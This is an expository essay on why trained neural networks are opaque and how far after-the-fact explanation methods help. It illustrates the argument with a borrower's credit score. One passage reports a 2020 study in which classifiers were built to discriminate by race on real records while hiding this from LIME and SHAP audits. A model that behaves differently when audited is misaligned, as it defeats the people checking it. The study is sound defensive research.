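Developers can explain why they chose a particular loss, number of layers and learning rate, but they can rarely say why a particular weight ended up at 0.37 and not 0.52. The best value for one weight depends on the current values of all the others.

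Researchers had trained networks by backpropagation since the 1980s, but deep networks took over image recognition only after 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with about 60 million weights in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The runner-up relied on visual features that its developers had designed by hand, whereas the winning network developed its own features in training. Arthur Samuel had chosen the features for his checkers program himself, but developers of deep networks left that to training as well.

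### One rule, two networks

A very small network shows what people can and cannot learn from weights. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should return 1, for "yes", if exactly one of them is 1. Its units use a function called relu, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into 0. At least two different networks do the job:

- Network A: relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
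- Network B: relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

| x₁ | x₂ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Network A counts the inputs that are 1 and cancels the result if there are two. Network B returns the difference between its inputs. Nobody could tell from these four outputs which network a machine was running. Training would not replace one with the other, because both have zero loss on all four cases, so the gradient is zero and the weights would not change.

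The two networks differ on other inputs. If both inputs are 0.5, network A returns 1 and network B returns 0. Someone who wants to rely on a network on untested inputs therefore has a reason to care about its procedure, even if its record so far is perfect.

Anyone can work out the procedures of A and B by looking at their weights, because each network has only two hidden units and four cases cover every input it should receive. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Twenty inputs of 0 or 1 give more than a million cases, and SmartCredit takes in about 100,000 integers.

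The number of units causes a further difficulty. For a given input, each relu unit either passes on its sum or returns 0. Once a person knows which units pass on their sums, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs, which is easy to write down. Network A has two relu units, so it can have at most four of these weighted sums. If SmartCredit's 1,280 units were relu units, it could have up to 2¹²⁸⁰, although far fewer would occur in practice. The weighted sum that gave Lucie her 550 might not apply to an applicant whose file differed slightly from hers.

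Reading time is therefore only part of the problem. At one weight per second, a person could read all of SmartCredit's weights in less than two days, but would need more than 30,000 years for a network with a trillion weights, a scale mentioned in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026). Even after reading all of SmartCredit's weights, the person would understand Lucie's score no better than she did. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) grants that a deep network is fully transparent mathematically, since all its weights can be inspected. He calls its logic "largely semantically unintelligible" because people cannot, in general, interpret the mathematics in terms of what the network makes predictions about.

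The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, a researcher who wants the best formula using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets of five to choose from. Many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1 per cent of the smallest, yet they use different variables and so suggest different explanations of the data. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

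Some differences between equally good networks are trivial. If developers change the order of the units in a layer and move their connections with them, the network computes the same thing. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, puts the number of equivalent orderings for a layer of n units at n!, which is more than 3.5 million when n is 10. Other differences matter to people. If the bank trained SmartCredit again from different starting weights, it might get a model that was just as accurate overall but gave Lucie a score of 600.

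Breiman made his point with formulas of five variables, so it applies to readable models as well as opaque ones. Even if the bank could follow every step of SmartCredit's procedure, an equally accurate model might use a different one, so the bank could not assume it had learned why borrowers default. Programmers could also have written either A or B by hand, but they could have said why they preferred counting to comparing. In a trained network, the choice may depend on the random numbers from which training began.

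### Algorithm, code and run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help locate what people do not know about a network. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run of the program, with particular hardware and data.

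People can have any one of these without the others, even for a written program. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages. They knew the algorithm, but when they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists hadn't known about. In another of Creel's examples, cosmic rays change single bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which makes the data wrong even if the algorithm and the code are both correct.

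Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. People who say that nobody understands deep learning often fail to distinguish between the two. The following table separates them.

| | Written program | Training program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Usually known, because someone chose it | Known: change the weights to reduce the loss | Unknown, apart from its general form |
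| Code | Readable, but hard to map in a large program | Readable | Every weighted sum is visible, but not what each contributes |
| Run | Often recoverable from logs | Developers can record it but may not be able to explain it | Anyone with access can record every number |

Mathematicians understood the algorithm in Appel and Haken's program but could not go through its run. With a trained network, the situation is almost the reverse. A patient person could go through a single run of a modest network such as SmartCredit number by number and still not know which algorithm the network followed.

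Creel and Duede agree on what people can observe, but Duede goes slightly further and concludes that networks lack structural transparency too. Creel allows that people know in one sense how a small network works as code, since they can trace each unit's response. Duede replies in effect that nobody can explain how the weights carry out an algorithm nobody has identified.

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million collisions a second, and automatic procedures discard all but about 100. Creel reports that when one of the collider's working groups considered using deep learning to do the sorting, some physicists called the change "a nightmare". Reading the training program would have shown them exactly how it adjusted the weights, but not why the network had discarded a particular collision. If the network had discarded something new to physics, they would have had no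 data in which to notice the mistake.

### What makes a trained network opaque

Some opacity has nothing to do with training. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell separates opacity caused by deliberate secrecy by companies and states, by a lack of technical knowledge, and by the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them. A court could order the bank to publish SmartCredit's weights, and Lucie could take a course in mathematics, but she would not learn from either what the unit with 13,483 was for. Creel quotes Burrell as attributing the third kind of opacity to a "mismatch" between optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason.

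Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among explainable AI researchers that AI systems are opaque both because they are complex and because they lack readable symbols. Philosophers disagree about which matters more. Trained networks differ from older programs mainly in degree if the cause is complexity, but they may differ in kind if the cause is that nobody gave their parts a meaning.

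Søgaard defends the first answer. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from its training data. Similarly, a doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier cancer patients.

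Søgaard looks for the source of each kind of opacity by taking a small, easily understood model and adding one property of deep networks at a time. One of his models is a decision tree, a nested set of if-then questions, that returns 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. With colour and shape as the two inputs, this is the opposite of the rule that networks A and B carry out. The tree is nonlinear, meaning that no simple weighted sum of its inputs could do the same job, but it is easy to understand, so he concludes that nonlinearity is not enough to make a model opaque. A tree with a million nested questions would be opaque, however, so size is enough for inference-opacity. He traces training-opacity to updating the weights on small batches of data, because the result can depend on the order of the batches.

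The argument about size works for the model as a whole, but less well for a single decision. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints is about 20 questions deep. If the bank used one, an employee could show Lucie the 20 questions that led to her score, such as whether she had paid her card bill late, and she could dispute any of the answers. In a dense network of the same size, most of the weights may contribute to every score, so there may be no short list of answers for her to dispute.

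Paul Humphreys defends something closer to the second answer. In his later work he described deep networks as representationally opaque, meaning people cannot tell how the trained model represents the things it is about. People design the hardware and the architecture, but *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* quotes him as writing that "the details of the internal representations are constructed by the computer, not by humans". These representations are implicit, so people have to work out what they refer to, and distributed, so a single feature may be spread over many units. SmartCredit, for example, may have no unit for French film fans even if it takes points off for following them.

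Psychiatrists who work with brain scans have traditionally helped developers choose measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex, and any colleague can ask how they made a measurement and why it matters. A deep network can instead extract its own features from the pixels, and these may not match anything psychiatrists have a name for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* accepts this but argues that Humphreys neglects other parts of the work that scientists still control.

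Søgaard replies to this kind of argument that scientists constantly use variables that they cannot observe or that combine several others, and find them easy enough to understand if the combinations are small. Networks A and B support him. Nobody gave their hidden units a meaning, but a reader can see that one of A's units returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. So a part that nobody designed can still have a function that people can describe. This does not show that every unit in a large network has such a function, and whether researchers can find such functions is an empirical question (see Reading the inside of a network).

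In 2022, Florian Boge drew a different distinction, between the opacity of how a network changes in response to data and the opacity of what it has learned. He argued that people can reduce either without reducing the other. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, for instance, measured how much information each layer of a network carried about its inputs and outputs during training. They used artificial patterns of dots that could have represented almost anything, so their results concerned how the network learned and added no knowledge of a subject such as physics.

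Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek did the opposite in 2018. They trained networks to spot signs of a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then removed the information about one physical quantity at a time to see whether performance fell. In one version, performance fell to chance once they removed the information about mass. In another, the physicists also had to remove a second quantity, related to the directions in which particles flew off. This showed what information the networks had relied on, but not how training had led them to rely on it. The physicists already knew which quantities to try because they had simulated the data, but scientists looking for something unknown would not have that knowledge.

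Boge held that simulations have no counterpart to the opacity of what was learned, because the people who write a simulation build their existing ideas about its subject into the code. This supports the strong reading well, but only for simulations. Søgaard doubts the broader claim that only deep networks have this kind of opacity, because people commonly say that other learning methods are inference-opaque too. If he is right, the important division is between writing a procedure and deriving one from data, which predates deep learning.

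Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for when people do not understand how a network's weights change during training and the patterns that appear as they change. This is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the final weights came from the data. In grokking, for example, a network suddenly starts to do well on new cases long after it has fitted its training data. Developers may be unable to explain this even though they have full access to the training process.

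Stein and Raidl compare training to complex natural systems and identify three sources of the difficulty. The outcome may depend on small differences in the starting weights, just as the slightest push can decide which way a ball rolls off the ridge of a roof. Training also involves feedback, because each update changes the weights used to compute the next one. Finally, the course of training depends on the data. Stein and Raidl argue that developers could not remove these properties without changing how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent. Nguyen observes that networks are fully specified in code and mathematics, but researchers can predict only some regularities in their behaviour, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance.

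This qualifies the idea that people understand the training procedure. They understand the update rule completely but often cannot explain its results, much as meteorologists understand the equations of the atmosphere better than they understand a given storm. Learning opacity is therefore poor evidence for a new kind of relationship with computers, since weather simulations also have feedback and depend on small initial differences. It is also separate from the question Lucie asks. As Søgaard argues, a network could in principle get the same weights by chance, without training, and its outputs would be just as hard to explain.

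### Large software and the reasons for its parts

Weinberger states the case for a sharp break most directly. "Machine learning works radically differently from traditional programming", he writes. He grants that a trained model must generalise from its data to work on new cases, but argues that people usually cannot apply its generalisations without running the model. In his example, a pattern of veins in the eye might predict arthritis only if 50 other factors in a patient's health record have certain values. By contrast, a doctor could remember MYCIN's rule about tetracycline and children and use it without a computer.

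AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined trained networks with a search procedure that people had written and that used the rules of Go. Weinberger therefore overstates the break with written programs when he says that machine learning became the best Go player in history without being told the rules. The opacity of trained models also does not prove his suggestion that they may work because they reflect how complex the world really is, so that "the world is the real black box". Developers could train a network with a million weights to answer yes if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Its weights would be very hard to read, although the rule fits in less than a line.

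In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, credited his colleague Chris Olah with saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". This describes the weights well, but not the parts of the system that people still design.

People did not understand large written programs either, which is an obvious objection to drawing a sharp break between written and trained programs. Weizenbaum had complained of this in the 1970s, and by 1987 it was a commonplace. That year the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a debate between him and the computer scientist Klaus Haefner. Eurozine quotes the moderator, Michael Haller, as remarking that complex operations are often impenetrable even to the people who programmed them, who then treat the program as a black box and look only at the output for a given input. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of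 the founders of AI research, had taken the opposite view in 1976. Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* quotes their statement that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and "can open them up and look inside". Both remarks can be true, since people may open a program and fail to understand what they find.

Defenders of the strong reading can reply that each part of a large program, even a strange one, was written by someone who could have explained the reason for it. In the 1950s Norman Phillips built a simulated atmosphere that became unstable after a few weeks of simulated time because errors built up in the calculation. Akio Arakawa later stabilised models of this kind with a method that kept kinetic energy constant, although in the real atmosphere friction turns some of it into heat. A climate scientist who finds this method in the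 code may think it physically wrong, but can learn that it is there to keep the simulation stable.

The reply becomes weaker as a program fills up with kludges, quick patches like those Minsky described. Creel observes that kludges can make it impossible to know which algorithm a climate model carries out. The only reason for such a patch may be that the program failed without it. Similarly, the only reason for a weight is that the loss was higher without it. A written program that consisted entirely of kludges would be nearly as opaque as a trained network, and its programmers might not be able to explain it much better.

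Still, a programmer adds a kludge to fix a particular failure, and another programmer can remove it and see the failure return. This rarely works with a single weight. Researchers can often delete most of the weights in a trained network with little loss of accuracy, so removing one usually shows nothing about what it did. To learn what the weights do, they have to find which groups of weights work together, and no programmer has marked those groups as functions or files.

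The objection from large software therefore succeeds against the claim that people used to understand the programs they relied on. It is weaker against the claim about authorship, because even a badly patched program has parts that someone once had a reason to write. In a trained model, people have reasons for the data, the loss and the design, which concern the model as a whole. Someone should be able to tell Lucie why the bank trained SmartCredit on those old files, but perhaps nobody ever knew why following fans of French film lowered her score.

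## Explanations added after the fact, and what people learn from them

A bank could test whether Lucie's taste in films lowered her score by deleting the French film fans from her file, running SmartCredit again and comparing the two scores. It would not need to interpret any of the model's weights. From about 2016, researchers turned experiments of this kind into popular methods for explaining trained models. These methods produce after-the-fact explanations, which are accounts of an output made by a separate method once the model has produced it. Beisbart and Räz report that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes such methods from efforts at transparency, which aim to show how a model works. MYCIN displayed the rules it had used, but an explanation from a separate method may not match what the model did. Researchers therefore have to test its faithfulness, the degree to which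 it describes what produced the output.

### LIME and the local surrogate

One approach is to replace a complicated model with a simple one that only has to work near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called their version LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Suppose a classifier has labelled a message as being about atheism and not Christianity. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words, perhaps ten, to the results, giving more influence to copies that closely resemble the original. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

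L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, πₓ measures how close each copy is to the input x, L is the mismatch between f and g near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The simple model g is called a local surrogate. The two terms pull against each other, because a surrogate with more words can match the classifier more closely but is harder to read.

Ribeiro and his colleagues tried LIME on a real classifier of this kind that labelled 94 per cent of its test messages correctly. The explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages collected elsewhere, the classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A version trained on cleaned-up messages scored lower on the original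 test, at 88.6 per cent, but reached 69 per cent on the web pages. Although the worse classifier had the higher test score, crowd workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better one from the explanations.

In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labeled an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, and the model had one glaring fault. The experiment therefore shows that LIME can expose such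 a fault, but not how often it would expose a subtle one.

To measure faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers simple enough to read, which relied on at most ten features for any input. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. Nobody has a list of the inputs that matter to SmartCredit, so LIME's answer can't be checked in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that local surrogates of this form cannot capture every behaviour. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, removing patches of the image will not reveal that. And if the model's output bends sharply even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it well. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, including its use of a random sample of altered inputs. Two runs on the same file might therefore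 give Lucie different lists.

### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to models by treating an input's features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. They called the method SHAP.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, using feature A, a record of late payments, and feature B, a low income. Write v for the model's estimate when it has only the features in brackets:

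- v(none) = 0.2
- v(A) = 0.5
- v(B) = 0.3
- v(A, B) = 0.9

The two features together raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.9. Each feature's share of that 0.7 increase depends on which one the model receives first, so Shapley's rule averages the shares over every possible order.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
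| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The explanation is therefore that late payments contributed 0.45 and low income 0.25. For any number of features, the general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

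Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to split an output into a sum of contributions while meeting three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit if the model changes so that the feature matters more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. Lundberg and Lee's result is a strong argument for Shapley values if people want a sum, but it does not show that a sum describes the model well.

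In the example, late payments alone add 0.3 and low income alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 of the increase appears only when a borrower has both, perhaps because people on low incomes find it harder to catch up once they have fallen behind. Shapley's rule gives half of this interaction to each feature, so 0.3 becomes 0.45 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. A second model could have v(none) = 0.2, v(A) = 0.65, v(B) = 0.45 and v(A, B) = 0.9. In this model, late payments (A) add 0.45 and low income (B) adds 0.25 in either order, so there is no interaction, but the Shapley values are the same. A borrower who wants to know what would happen without her late payments therefore needs to know which model the bank uses, because her estimate would fall by 0.6 under the first and by 0.45 under the second.

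Networks A and B from the previous section, which return 1 if exactly one input is 1, are an even harder case. If both inputs are 1 and a missing input counts as 0, whichever input is added first raises the output by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so the average contribution of each is zero. A reader would conclude that neither input mattered, although changing either one would reverse the answer. Because Shapley values depend only on outputs, the explanation is the same for both networks, though one counts its inputs and the other compares them. An explanation can therefore satisfy all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions without describing how the network computes its output.

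Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values the feature might have had. People often assume that the features are independent of one another to make this easier to compute. A bank that did so might use SmartCredit to score an applicant with a surgeon's salary and a student's employment history. The model's training data may have contained no such file, so its output is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate, and the explanations often failed to reveal the discrimination.

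The contributions also depend on the group with which the bank compares an applicant. When a model is a weighted sum of independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula calculates a feature's contribution by multiplying its weight by its distance from the group's average. The small model in the previous section learned to deduct three points for each late payment. If Lucie has two late payments and the average applicant has one, her late payments contribute 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 points to her deduction. If the bank compares her with people who average two, they contribute nothing, and if the group averages three, they count three points in her favour. All three figures are correct, and the model deducts six points for her late payments in every case.

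### Saliency maps

For images, researchers often present explanations as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output. The simplest kind uses gradients, as training does, but measures how the output would change if each pixel changed instead of each weight. Other methods modify this calculation to get cleaner maps. For example, guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

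A saliency map of a bird usually looks convincing if it highlights the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until none were left. Another trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels but could only guess on new images. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

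Maps based on the plain gradient and those from a method called GradCAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the values in the map switched between positive and negative, but people could still make out the bird. Adebayo and colleagues explained that this method multiplies the gradient by the image, so much of the outline comes from the photograph. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

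These tests can rule out a method but cannot show that its maps are right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomisation test's results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. They pointed out that the correct map is generally unknown. The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and the classifier's maps changed markedly when the researchers randomised its weights.

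Even a map that depends on the network in the right way may leave out what people want to know. In a 2019 example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same on a photograph of a dog. They showed which parts of the image the network was sensitive to, but not why those parts counted towards a dog in one case and a musical instrument in the other.

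### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People might get little from an explanation even if it were perfectly faithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using models simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a formula. For some, the formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while for others it used eight features. Some saw how much each feature added to the price, and others saw only the result. For ordinary flats, the formulas gave the same rounded prices, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

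The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model to help them. Those who saw how the two-feature formula worked were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature formula, although on average everyone would have done better by accepting the model's price for ordinary flats. They also reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no visible effect on their estimates.

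The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the flat had, so the predicted price was too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

The other two experiments suggest why. When people had to estimate every price before they encountered the model, those who saw its workings became better at correcting its mistakes. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual flats, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The numbers had probably distracted people from the unusual flats. Designers can fix that problem, and it does not show that transparency is harmful in itself. It does show that predicting a model and correcting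 it are different abilities. The participants were also members of the public doing a short, unfamiliar task for a few dollars, and a property valuer might have noticed the bathrooms at once.

Earlier studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in those studies were usually much better than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the model 87 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their score, but leaving the decision to the model would have raised it further.

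Bansal and his colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could catch some of the other's errors. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. All the groups with a model saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlights that LIME had chosen. For the law school questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had written or condensed from a textbook.

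On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. In the beer and law school tasks, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes there were easy to see, which may have taught people to be wary.

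Explanations had a clearer effect on how helpful people thought the model was. The researchers' own explanations also gave reasons for the alternative answer when the model was unsure. In the beer task, 70 per cent of participants who saw these explanations found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. For the law school questions, the figures were 63 and 45 per cent. Those who saw the explanations did not answer significantly more questions correctly in either task. A bank that asked customers whether its explanations made them feel better informed would learn little about whether the explanations had informed them.

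Later work has found the same overall pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the system made no significant difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in an exploratory analysis that explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more, largely when the predictions were wrong, without changing overall accuracy.

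However, these averages include very different kinds of explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when a system was unreliable. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, and that researchers should measure both how confident people feel and whether they recover from a system's errors. Some explanations may therefore help people catch mistakes, but designers cannot assume that theirs will without testing them.

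Such explanations also don't reliably help people predict what a complex model will do. The philosopher Andrés Páez reviews some of the evidence in his chapter *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), including a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues in which saliency maps gave people very limited help in anticipating how a network would label new images. In a 2021 experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw the rule behind a system's advice became better at naming the decisive factor, but no better at predicting the system's advice in new situations. Seeing examples of what would have changed the advice improved neither ability.

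No one in these experiments had a decision made about them. Lucie can contest her score without predicting other people's. She needs a claim about her own case that she can show to be false or unfair, such as that the French film fans lowered her score by 60 points. A Shapley value could give her such a claim, but the bank would choose the method and the comparison group, and she could not easily tell whether a different choice would have led to a different complaint.

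### Rudin, Krishnan and Páez on what to ask for

Rudin concludes that where the stakes are high, people should use models they can read from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. "Explanations must be wrong", she wrote in 2019, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the same as the model, making the original unnecessary. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. In her best-known example, she and her colleagues found a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

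Her argument that explanations must be wrong goes too far, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. MYCIN's explanation of a diagnosis listed the two rules it had used and left out the hundreds it had not. Her argument applies better to surrogates, which replace the model's calculation with a different one. If a surrogate agrees with SmartCredit on 90 per cent of applicants, it misreports SmartCredit's decision for the other 10 per cent, and Lucie cannot tell which group she is in. The bank would not have needed a surrogate if it had used three rules instead.

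Lipton objects that a model's form alone does not make it readable. He asks whether a person could work through the whole model, whether each part has an intelligible meaning, and whether people understand the algorithm that trained it. A linear formula with thousands of features fails the first test. Páez notes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that, by this measure, a compact neural network could be more transparent than a long list of rules. The experiments on flat prices raise a further problem for Rudin, because people who could read a two-feature formula were worse at catching its mistake. She could fairly reply that anyone auditing the formula would quickly see that it values each bathroom at $350,000, while an opaque model would give the auditor no such figure to check. Readable models may protect people mainly through auditors, even if most users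 never benefit from reading them. Rudin's case is harder to make for tasks such as recognising photographs, where nobody can write down meaningful features in advance.

Maya Krishnan doubts that people need interpretability. As Beisbart and Räz describe her 2020 argument, people want it as a means to other goals, such as justifying a model's outputs or detecting discrimination, which they can define and pursue directly. To find out whether SmartCredit disadvantages women, the bank could compare the default rates of men and women with the same score. The wolf classifier example also supports her argument, since anyone could have exposed the classifier's flaw by testing it on a photo of a wolf on grass.

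Beisbart and Räz reply that understanding a model may be valuable for its own sake, and that interpretability, like money, could be useful as a means to many ends. The wolf experiment also supports them. Fewer than half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanations. People can only test ideas that have occurred to them, and an explanation can suggest one even when it is too unreliable to settle the matter. This use is more modest than its inventors had in mind, but it doesn't require anyone to trust the explanation.

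Páez agrees with Rudin that surrogates are false, but draws a different conclusion. Philosophers of science have usually required that an explanation be true, and he argues that nobody can meet this condition for an opaque network. He therefore thinks people should aim for understanding, which doesn't always require literal truth. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, yet it helps passengers more than an accurate plan would. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for models that depart from the facts only in ways that don't matter for their purpose. He measures understanding by what people can do with a system, such as predict it, repair it or get a better result from it.

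By this standard, Páez thinks poorly of LIME and saliency maps on their own. They may show which features mattered to one output, but to predict what would happen in a new case, people also need a sense of how the features work together. He prefers a surrogate for the whole model, such as a small decision tree, provided its makers are open about where it fails.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defend the older notion of explanation. They argued in 2021 that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable, only harder to understand. On their view, a complete list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains the output just as laws and initial conditions explain a physical event. Páez answers that a list of weights has none of the generality of a law. He also claims that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings would perform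 equally well. This second objection is weak, because the bank has the file that contains SmartCredit's weights and knows which version it ran. His better point is that people who read such a list, like Lucie when she watched the numbers go by, can do nothing they could not do before.

Success in one use doesn't guarantee success in another, which is a difficulty for Páez. The people who saw the two-feature formula understood the model best if the test is prediction, but worse than those who saw no formula if the test is noticing an absurd price. Páez partly accepts this, because he thinks the right standard depends on the user and the context, but somebody then has to decide whose purpose counts. A decision tree that reproduces most of SmartCredit's scores might be true enough for a manager estimating how many loans the bank will refuse next year, and still give the wrong reason for refusing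 Lucie.

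## The demand for reasons in law, and who answers for an output

If the bank gives Lucie the wrong reason for refusing her, someone should have to put it right. Accountability is the duty to give reasons for an outcome and bear its consequences. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were losing accountability as they handed decisions over to computers, and she described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies those barriers to trained models.

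She called one barrier "many hands", because so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is at fault for a mistake. At Lucie's bank, one team may have chosen the old files, another the design of the network and a third the score needed for a loan. Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues think trained models make this excuse more plausible, because even a good model makes mistakes. If developers promise that a skin cancer detector will be right 94 per cent of the time, they can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6 per cent. People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Finally, software companies own their products but use licence terms to avoid liability for the harm those products cause.

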